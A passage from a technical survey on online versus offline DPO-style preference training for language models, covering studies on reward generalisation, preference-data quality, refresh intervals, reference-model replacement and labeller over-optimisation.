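The other task made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. The reward model judges without the reference summary, so it would have to infer that text to score a response accurately, and a model that could infer the text could generate it as its own summary. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and an additional online round scored 0.352. A second offline pass raised the score to 0.358, so the policy still had room to improve when the online round failed to help.

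Both results match the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer possible responses when summaries are very short, so stored pairs cover more of them. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference summary, so it will label fresh responses poorly, and there is no reason to expect poor labels to help. The experiments show that the online advantage depends on the task and on what the reward model can learn, but not that a restricted search over policies causes it.

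The argument that DPO has to learn the harder skill also has a gap. As the discussion of SimPO showed, a policy can rank a pair correctly by DPO's measure and still be unlikely to write the better response. Learning to judge through a policy may still be harder for another reason, such as how the implicit reward generalises.

### How explicit and implicit rewards generalise

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward function. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model pick the preferred response. They trained 2B and 7B Gemma models and a 7B Mistral model on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested each model on held-out pairs from the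 same dataset and on five other datasets.

On familiar data, neither reward had an advantage, with the explicit reward more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across five training and testing set-ups, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately, using the 2B model. To change the prompts, they took models trained on Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. To change the responses, they took models trained on UltraFeedback and tested them on responses that Llama 3 8B had written to prompts from that dataset. The explicit reward did better in both tests. The second test is especially relevant to online training, where the policy keeps producing responses unlike those in the original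 pairs.

Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward model fit human labels better than DPO's implicit reward even on familiar data. At 1.4B parameters, the validation likelihood of the labels was 0.593 under the explicit reward model and 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward. A version of DPO without a reference model reached 0.567, so both the reference model and the scoring through token probabilities seem to have reduced the fit. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, because accuracy depends only on whether a pair is ordered correctly, while likelihood also depends on the model's confidence.

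Two rewards that start from the same network and learn from the same pairs can still generalise differently, and the effect of a single update suggests why. An explicit reward is the inner product of a learned vector and the hidden embedding $h$ of the whole response. If training raises the score of one response and the embeddings stay fixed, the score of another response with embedding $h'$ changes in proportion to $h\cdot h'$. The scores of two responses with similar embeddings therefore rise together, even if the responses use different words.

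An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of token $b$ in one response, where the model's next-token probabilities are $p$. For token $a$ in another response, where the probabilities are $q$, the log-probability changes in proportion to

$$(h\cdot h')\Big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-p_a-q_b+\sum_v p_vq_v\Big)$$

$h$ and $h'$ are the embeddings at those two positions, and $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives 50% to "correct", 40% to "right" and 10% to a third word at both positions. Raising the probability of "correct" in one response gives a coefficient of +0.42 for "correct" in the other, but −0.48 for "right". The update can therefore lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same thing in different words.

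*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives limits on such coefficients for a model that judges responses by answering "Yes" or "No". Training the model to answer "Yes" for a chosen response gives a coefficient that is never negative and at most 2. The answer is the same token however the response is worded. This suggests that the implicit reward is weak because it ties the score to the words of the response, rather than because it uses token probabilities.

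The calculation leaves out changes to the embeddings and the effect of the rejected response. In real training, a model can learn that two wordings are equivalent, so the formula shows why an implicit reward may generalise worse, but not how much worse.

### Tests that separate the explanations

If fresh responses help mainly because a separate reward model ranks them well, changing the model that ranks them should change the result, even if the same policy generates the responses. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO on the 2B Gemma model. One run ranked new responses with an explicit reward model, and the other used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

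| Judge of new responses | After offline DPO (%) | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Over two rounds, fresh responses added 3.8 points when the explicit judge ranked them and 1.0 when the implicit one did, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the ranking. Tang and colleagues measured how accurately their policies and proxy models ranked responses, but did not vary the judge that ranked the fresh responses. This result partly fills that gap, but it comes from a single experiment on a small model and has no error bars.

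Another test keeps training offline but has the starting policy write the stored pairs. Swamy and colleagues had their 1.4B SFT model write two summaries of each post and asked GPT-4o to choose between them. Offline DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%, and online DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8%. The gap was 2.0 points, down from 6.4 when the stored pairs came from the original human dataset. This is consistent with much of the usual gap coming from stored responses that the policy would not have written.

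A further online round starting from the offline DPO model raised the win rate to 65.2%. Both the original pairs and the reward model's training data came from the SFT model, so the extra 8.4 points cannot be due to more varied human-collected data. The improvement is consistent with the view that a reward model can still improve a policy after DPO on the same labels has stopped improving it, and with the simpler view that new pairs help because they include the policy's current mistakes.

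Swamy and colleagues found little support for the idea that extra samples help just by making optimisation easier, without adding information. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and used the reward model to label the added responses, but win rates rose by only 0.5 points at 1.4B and 0.4 at 2.8B. The test did not vary how many responses the policy generated for each prompt or how recent they were, so it does not rule out a computational benefit from better-targeted samples.

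The generation–verification hypothesis also predicts a larger online advantage on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by agents. Swamy and colleagues proposed testing this in future work. A larger advantage on these tasks would be ambiguous, because longer responses are also harder to cover with stored data. To distinguish the two causes, an experimenter could fix response length and vary how hard the responses are to judge, using the same number of stored and fresh pairs and the same KL divergence in every comparison.

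## What makes stored preference data good enough

Offline training takes less compute than online training, but its results depend heavily on the dataset, as Ivison and colleagues found with DPO. A fair comparison with fresh responses requires good stored pairs, and several 2025 studies investigated which properties make them good.

The case against offline training also depends on the choice of loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that most evidence for an online advantage comes from DPO and similar losses. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such losses cannot improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Their own offline loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8B Llama 3 model, compared with 16.7% for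 DPO. They consider it an open possibility that better offline losses would remove the online advantage.

### Chosen and rejected responses in theory

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the policy that DPO aims for directly from the dataset. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

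$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO raises the probability of a response if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The paper concludes from this formula that the chosen responses matter most. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the best policy reproduces the chosen responses. The rejected responses have to differ from the chosen ones, but making them worse may change little. An answer that almost never appears among the chosen responses gets a low ratio whether it makes up 5% or 20% of the rejected ones.

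A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Early on, every pair has a weight of about one half. Lowering the log-probability of the policy's own samples by equal amounts has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses must still sum to 1. To a first approximation, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

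which is SFT on the chosen responses plus a weak KL penalty. The approximation holds while the scaled margins are small, so it becomes less accurate as the policy learns to separate the pairs. It also doesn't describe ordinary online DPO, where the policy writes both responses and the chosen ones improve along with it.

### Varying each side of the pair

To test these claims, the researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Allen Institute for AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had gone through SFT but no preference training. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations from LAION. A 27B reward model ranked the five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

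| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| best | medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| best | low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| best | worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| high | worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| medium | worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| low | worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing high-ranked rejected responses with the worst ones added 2.9 points, while replacing low-ranked chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points. The second change helped more even though it moved the average reward score less, by 4.0 units compared with 5.3.

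Better chosen responses also widen the score gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. With the gap at about 3.5 units, raising the chosen responses' average score from −5.2 to −3.0 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the chosen responses fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added only 1.4 percentage points, and in another pair of runs, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

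These large effects appear mostly on AlpacaEval 2. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% across the UltraFeedback runs in the table above. Every Open Assistant 2 run lowered the model's score on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

The researchers also compared SFT on the best responses with DPO that paired those responses with rejected ones from the current policy. On UltraFeedback, SFT reached 35.8% and DPO 37.6%. They read this as support for their second theorem. SFT also came within a point of ordinary DPO trained on the best and worst stored responses. When the chosen responses are much better than the model's own, copying them can be enough to do well on this benchmark. Ordinary DPO led SFT by more on other benchmarks, scoring 77.4% against 74.1% on IFEval and 62.2% against 57.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a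 model repeats common misconceptions.

### Mixing stored and on-policy pairs

A developer can also replace a small part of a stored dataset with on-policy pairs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the researchers had the starting model write eight responses before DPO began and kept the one with the highest reward score. If that response scored higher than the stored chosen response, it became the chosen response and the stored one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the stored rejected response.

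When the best stored responses were used as the chosen ones, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. GSM8K accuracy rose by about one point, and the TruthfulQA score fell by about two.

With weaker chosen responses, the paper reports a gain from 25.8% to 27.7%. Even this gain may be overstated, because the 25.8% baseline matches the run with low-ranked chosen responses, while the mixed runs seem to have used medium-ranked ones. The baseline for medium-ranked responses was 26.7%, which would make the gain only one point.

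The paper concludes that on-policy pairs amplify the benefit of good stored data but cannot make up for poor data. The replacement rule may be one reason. When the stored chosen response is excellent, the model's own best attempt usually loses to it and becomes the rejected response, so the pair contrasts something the model would write with something better. The researchers did not report how often each kind of replacement happened. They also did not test on-policy shares above 20%, citing earlier reports that a large share can make training unstable.

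### Preference pairs from two weak models

The chosen responses do not seem to set a limit on what DPO can achieve. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference pairs can help a model even when both responses are worse than its own. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove responses from any model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained that model and the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what remained. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

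| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT taught the models to imitate worse responses. DPO improved them slightly with the same data.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe, again starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The original Tülu 3 preference data contain responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about \$10,000. The replacement data used the same prompts but no judge. A small model wrote the chosen responses and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected responses, because the researchers assumed the larger model's response would usually be better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

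| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original. However, the Qwen 3B model scored 63.1% on the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2% for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so some of the gain could come from imitating better maths. The 1.5B Qwen model gives cleaner evidence. It scored 66.2% on GSM8K, about ten points below the Tülu model's 76.0%, yet DPO on its responses raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8%.

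The size rule was a reasonable labeller. It matched GPT-4o's choices on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the pairs with those choices left the average almost unchanged, at 62.9 compared with 63.4. The recipe also worked for OLMo 2, another open model. The same two Qwen models generated new pairs for the prompts in OLMo 2's official preference data, and DPO on these pairs worked about as well as DPO on the official ones.

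### Why a difference can teach when both examples are worse

Geng and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a task where a response's quality is just its number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
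| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT trained the model to match a target, so it moved towards three headings. DPO pushed the model towards more headings without setting a target number, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can overshoot badly when more of something is not always better.

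The formula for DPO's best policy predicts such gains. Suppose answers to a prompt are poor, fair or good, and the model being trained already gives good answers more often than either model that supplied the data.

| Answer | Among rejected | Among chosen | Reference model | DPO optimum, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| Fair | 28% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Good | 2% | 10% | 30% | 66% |

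Good answers make up only 10% of the chosen responses, so SFT on those responses would make the model worse. But good answers are five times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference model's probability by that ratio. With $\beta=0.1$, it would multiply by the ratio's tenth power. The quality of the chosen responses therefore limits how good the trained model can be only in the special case described earlier, where the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$.

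This example assumes that the data contain some good answers. According to another theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, an update doesn't change the probability of a response that is absent from the data. The proof assumes that the log-ratio of each response can be adjusted separately. Real models share parameters between responses, which is how a model trained on answers with two and three headings learned to write 81 headings.

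To study learning beyond the examples, Geng and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a single vector. In their set-up, a model's error rate is proportional to the angle between its vector and the correct one, rising from 0% at 0° to 100% at 180°. Two teacher models label the data, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels over the worse teacher's.

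Suppose a student is 40° from the correct direction, with an accuracy of 78%. The better of two teachers is at 60° (67%) and the worse is at 80° (56%), all on the same side, and all three vectors have length 1. Imitating the better teacher adds its vector to the student's, which moves the student to 50° and lowers its accuracy to 72%. Preference training instead adds the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, which moves the student to about 26° and raises its accuracy to 86%. This works because the teachers make many of the same mistakes, and the subtraction cancels most of them.

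The difference still contains some error, so the theorem limits how long training should last. It also requires the useful part of the difference to outweigh any part that reinforces the student's mistakes. Training can do harm if the better teacher shares more of those mistakes than the worse one. Geng and colleagues show that this is rare when the vectors have many dimensions, because most teachers' errors are then nearly unrelated to the student's. But language models learn from overlapping text, so their mistakes may be less independent than the theorem assumes.

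### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations and trained the Tülu model on the dataset from each pair. They had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose as the difference in average rating between the paired models grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

Better chosen responses made DPO more effective, but further improvement added little once the model generating them was about as good as the Tülu model. Responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, gave smaller gains than their difference from the rejected responses would predict. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the Tülu model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from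 the 3B model. The Tülu model had already gone through SFT on strong responses, so it may have had less to learn from more SFT.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than the Tülu model's own that lowering their probability suppressed good behaviour.

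### When stored responses beat fresh ones

Neither of these studies included a fully online run, but the two-round experiments of Sun and colleagues compared stored and fresh pairs directly. Llama 3 8B Instruct did better with fresh pairs in both rounds, Phi-2 did better with stored pairs in both rounds, and Zephyr did best with stored pairs followed by fresh ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B resembled Phi-2. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

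| Round 1 | Round 2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Pythia-6.9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| stored | – | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| fresh | – | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| stored | stored | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| stored | fresh | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| fresh | stored | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| fresh | fresh | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Stored pairs gave the better result for both models from each starting point. The Pythia model won so few comparisons that its results are weak evidence about either source, but the Qwen differences are larger.

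Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to their two stages of training. In their account, a model benefits most from varied responses during the first stage, preference injection, while quality matters more during the second, preference fine-tuning. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, and GPT-4 judged them better than the stored UltraFeedback responses, but the two responses in each pair were more alike.

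| Source of pairs | First round (%) | Second round, after one on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, the better responses from Llama 3 were no more useful than Zephyr's own. In the second round, they beat the UltraFeedback pairs by 5.5 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the first result to diversity and the second to quality.

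Both results have other possible explanations. The diversity measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which describes contrast within a pair more than variety across the dataset. UltraFeedback pairs usually come from two different models, while the other two sets pair two samples from one model, so the first-round result also fits the finding that DPO needs a large enough difference in quality between the two responses. In the second round, Zephyr had already trained on the UltraFeedback pairs but not on the other two sets, which could explain part of those sets' advantage.

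To decide which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues sample two responses from it and use the preference model to compare each with two stored responses to the same prompt. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, the next round should use fresh pairs. The check used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

Before the first round, the model's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr, 35% for Qwen, 23% for Phi-2 and 22% for Pythia. After a round of training on stored pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and fresh pairs then worked better, as predicted. The check was right about which source was better in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each.

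The check failed for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs. The preference model favoured Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, but stored pairs still gave the better result. The outcome of the check also depends on the judge, since Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the time in a length-controlled comparison judged by GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues derive the check from a theory about text distributions, but in practice it only tests whether the model already writes better responses than those in the dataset. The check was again right in most cases when the SLiC-HF loss replaced DPO. The exception was Llama 3. After a first round on stored pairs, the check recommended fresh pairs, but training on them cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two losses may be responsible.

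### Quality, difference and closeness to the starting policy

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that raising the quality of the chosen responses kept helping, while Geng and colleagues, who trained the same starting model, found that it soon stopped helping. Some of this apparent disagreement comes from the measure. The first study's largest effects were on AlpacaEval 2, which Geng and colleagues averaged with ten other benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The studies may also cover different ranges of quality. Many UltraFeedback responses come from models of 2023 or earlier, and the lower-ranked ones could well be worse than what the Tülu model writes, a range where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. The first study does not report how the Tülu model's own responses scored, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

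The datasets also differ in how their pairs were made. In the inexpensive ones, one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, so the same kinds of difference recur across pairs. Ranking responses from many models produces less regular differences, which may be harder to learn from unless the chosen responses are worth copying.

The results of Geng and colleagues conflict more deeply with those of Tang and colleagues, who found closeness to the SFT model more important than quality or contrast. Responses from Qwen, a different model family, improved the Tülu model by six points. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO that preferred the model's own responses to those of a 3B model added 0.4 points, while DPO on filtered UltraFeedback pairs written by older, weaker models added 0.6. These results are evidence against requiring at least one response to come from the policy.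 Closeness could still be important, since Geng and colleagues did not measure how likely the Tülu model was to write the Qwen responses, and two modern assistants may answer many prompts in much the same way.

The failures in the two studies look similar. Tang and colleagues got poor results when both responses came from policies trained well beyond the SFT model, even if one response was clearly better, and good results when the SFT model wrote one of them. Geng and colleagues found that training hurt the model when both responses came from much stronger models, but not when a strong model's response was paired with a weak model's. In each case, the harmful pairs taught the model to avoid responses better than its own. The quality of the rejected response relative to the policy's own responses may therefore matter more than either study's main conclusion suggests, although neither study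 varied it separately.

A similar account can explain Zephyr's first round. The model had gone through SFT only, and its answers averaged less than half the length of Llama 3's. Two samples from such a model differ little, and the preference model used to rank them had only 0.4 billion parameters. UltraFeedback's answers were longer and differed more from each other. To strengthen on-policy training, Swamy and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues sampled many responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. Sun and colleagues sampled only two, so their results show that stored pairs can beat a basic form of on-policy training, but not that they would beat a stronger one.

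## How often responses are refreshed, and what published recipes do

A developer can generate all the training pairs once, or generate new ones every few hundred updates or at every update. More frequent refreshes keep the pairs closer to what the policy currently produces, but make training slower and harder to organise. Several experiments have measured how stale responses can become before results get worse.

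### The loop of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current policy. This copy, the sampler, stays frozen until the next round.
2. Use the sampler to generate several responses to each prompt in the next batch.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, an answer checker, a prompted language model or human labellers.
4. Form a pair for each prompt, often from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Skip the prompt if all its responses have the same score.
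5. Keep the reference model fixed or replace it with the sampler.
6. Make $s$ updates with the DPO loss on these pairs, then return to step 1.

If training uses each pair once, a response is between 0 and $s-1$ updates old when the policy learns from it. With $s=100$, the average age is about 50 updates. Setting $s=1$ gives fully online DPO, and never returning to step 1 gives a single offline round. Lanchantin and colleagues call the settings in between "semi-online". They use "iterative" for the slower version that makes a full pass over the dataset before each refresh.

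*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways stored responses can differ from the policy's own. The model that wrote them may differ from the policy at the start of training, which is the initial distribution shift, and the policy then changes during training, which is the gradual distribution shift. Having the starting policy write the response pairs removes only the initial shift, while refreshing them during training limits the gradual one.

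### DPO with new pairs at every update

Guo and colleagues tested the fully online extreme, with new responses generated at every training step. A small version of Google's PaLM 2 model wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, a large version chose the better response in each pair, and the small model then received one DPO update. The large model scored each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the response shown first.

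The policy's parameters affect both the responses it generates and the loss on those responses. Each update differentiates only the loss, treating the responses and labels as fixed data, so it is the same update that offline DPO would make on those pairs.

Human raters compared the online model with one that offline DPO had trained on the original human-labelled pairs.

| Task | Online preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Offline preferred (%) |
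|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

On summaries, raters also preferred online IPO to offline IPO (64.8% to 3.7%) and online SLiC to offline SLiC (71.4% to 1.6%). Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

Fresh responses may explain only part of these gaps, because the online runs also used labels from a large language model, while the offline runs used human labels. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time over offline DPO and two forms of reinforcement learning on a reward model. One of the reinforcement learning methods also used AI feedback and fresh responses, so something else must explain online DPO's lead over it, such as the loss, the separate reward model or the tuning.

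### How stale responses can become

Tang and colleagues tested intermediate degrees of shuffling the saved online pairs. As they shuffled the pairs more, the policy's win rate at a given KL divergence stayed about constant at first, then fell significantly. They interpret this as tolerance of slightly off-policy data. Shuffling differs somewhat from delay because it also moves some pairs earlier in training, so the policy trains on responses from a later version of itself. In iterative DPO, stale responses always come from an earlier version.

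Lanchantin and colleagues varied the delay directly by changing $s$. The table adds their semi-online runs to the earlier offline and online results. In these results, GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
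| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On math problems, refreshing responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. Each update used 64 problems, so one sampler could generate responses for 6,400 problems before it needed replacing.

Results for ordinary user requests are less uniform. With a refresh every 10 updates, the policy came within 1.5 points of online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard. When GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard instead, the gap was less than 2 points. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, which holds for most of these comparisons. All the semi-online runs beat offline DPO.

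Refreshing responses every 100 updates was too unstable for the user requests. That training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered the whole set. The runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for mathematics, and a weaker penalty lets the policy move further between refreshes. An interval that works in one setting may therefore be too long in another.

The distance the policy has moved since it generated the responses is probably a better measure of staleness than the number of updates. In their toy problem, Tajwar and colleagues tracked this distance as the KL divergence between the current policy and the copy that had generated the data. With larger batches of new responses, the divergence peaked higher between refreshes and the policy learned more slowly.

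The online and semi-online mathematics runs replaced the reference model whenever they replaced the sampler, but the offline run kept its reference model fixed. The 5-point gap between offline and online DPO on Math500 may therefore reflect the updated reference model as well as the fresher responses. The reference model stayed fixed in all the runs on user requests, so the much larger gap there is better evidence that fresh responses help.

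### Reusing the same responses

Responses also become stale when the policy is updated several times on the same batch. Tajwar and colleagues studied this separately from the delay caused by generating large batches. In the Min Length task, which rewards shorter responses, PPO learned about as much per update when it used each batch eight times as when it used each batch once. Reusing batches eight times required one eighth as many responses for the same number of updates.

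Best-of-N improved when it used each batch twice instead of once, but heavier reuse hurt it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference from PPO to PPO's clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed too much. Best-of-N has no such limit, so repeated training on old responses pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them.

Clipping cannot be the whole explanation, because the PPO runs with large batches also used it, and stale responses still slowed learning in the same task. Results on the toy problem were also irregular. Reward-weighted regression learned faster with five updates per batch than with two, and faster with ten than with seven. Small differences between reuse settings are therefore weak evidence about which setting is best.

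DPO has a partial substitute for clipping, because the weight it gives a pair shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses. With a very small $\beta$, however, the weight hardly shrinks, so it offers little protection.

### Whether to replace the reference model

When a developer replaces the reference model with the latest sampler, both log-ratios of every new pair start at zero. Each round then begins like a new DPO run, with a penalty for moving away from that sampler instead of the original SFT model. Xu and colleagues, who introduced BPO, argue that the penalty should be measured from the latest sampler because it generated the responses.

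The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 10,000 training pairs per task, regardless of how often the responses were refreshed. A reward model labeled the pairs and also compared the trained models' responses with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates for DPO, averaged over three seeds.

| Responses | Reference model | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
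|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | fixed | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| New at every update | fixed | 77.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| New at every update | replaced at every update | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| Two rounds | replaced once | 80.2 | 89.1 | – |

One extra round of labelling gave most of the benefit of online DPO on helpfulness. On summaries, it did better than online DPO with a fixed reference model. But the two-round runs changed both the responses and the reference model. On summaries, generating new responses at every update added 5.2 points, and also replacing the reference model added another 12.3. On harmlessness, nearly all the gain came from the new responses.

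A short calculation shows why replacing the reference model can have such a large effect. Suppose every round reaches its optimum under the same reward $r$. The first round multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and each later round applies that factor again to the result. After $R$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_R(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

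where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the same policy that a single round would reach with $\beta/R$ in place of $\beta$. If the labeller overrates a response by 0.2 relative to another and $\beta=0.1$, the response gains a factor of about 7.4 over the other in the first round. After five rounds, the factor is about 22,000. Real rounds usually stop well before their optimum, so the effect is weaker in practice.

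Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in all their runs, so part of BPO's gain may come from a weaker overall penalty. BPO still did better than training with a higher-quality fixed reference model, which suggests that the reference model's quality doesn't explain the gain. Testing the effect of the weaker penalty would require a fixed reference model and a smaller $\beta$.

Replacing the reference model can also make training more or less stable. Xu and colleagues found that replacing it often could make training unstable. They stabilised it by training five sets of LoRA weights (small additions to a frozen model) and merging them afterwards. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online DPO on mathematics, responses could collapse to very short ones, and the reward on held-out problems fell. At the start of training, the model's short answers were more often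 correct than its long ones, so the pairs tended to favour short ones.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues more broadly that online DPO and similar methods use losses from offline training that nobody has adequately adapted to fresh data. It proposes an online method that learns from numerical AI rewards instead of choices between two responses. However, Lanchantin and colleagues found that ordinary online DPO with a fixed reference model performed about as well as GRPO on user requests, which is some evidence against a general need for new losses.

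Some corrections designed for offline DPO may be less useful online. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online runs on mathematics, adding an SFT term on the chosen responses brought no benefit because those responses had not lost much probability without it.

### Over-optimising the labeller

Repeated rounds can move the policy towards responses that the labeller overrates. Tang and colleagues suggest that the online policy's win rate eventually falls partly because their proxy model becomes less accurate on new responses.

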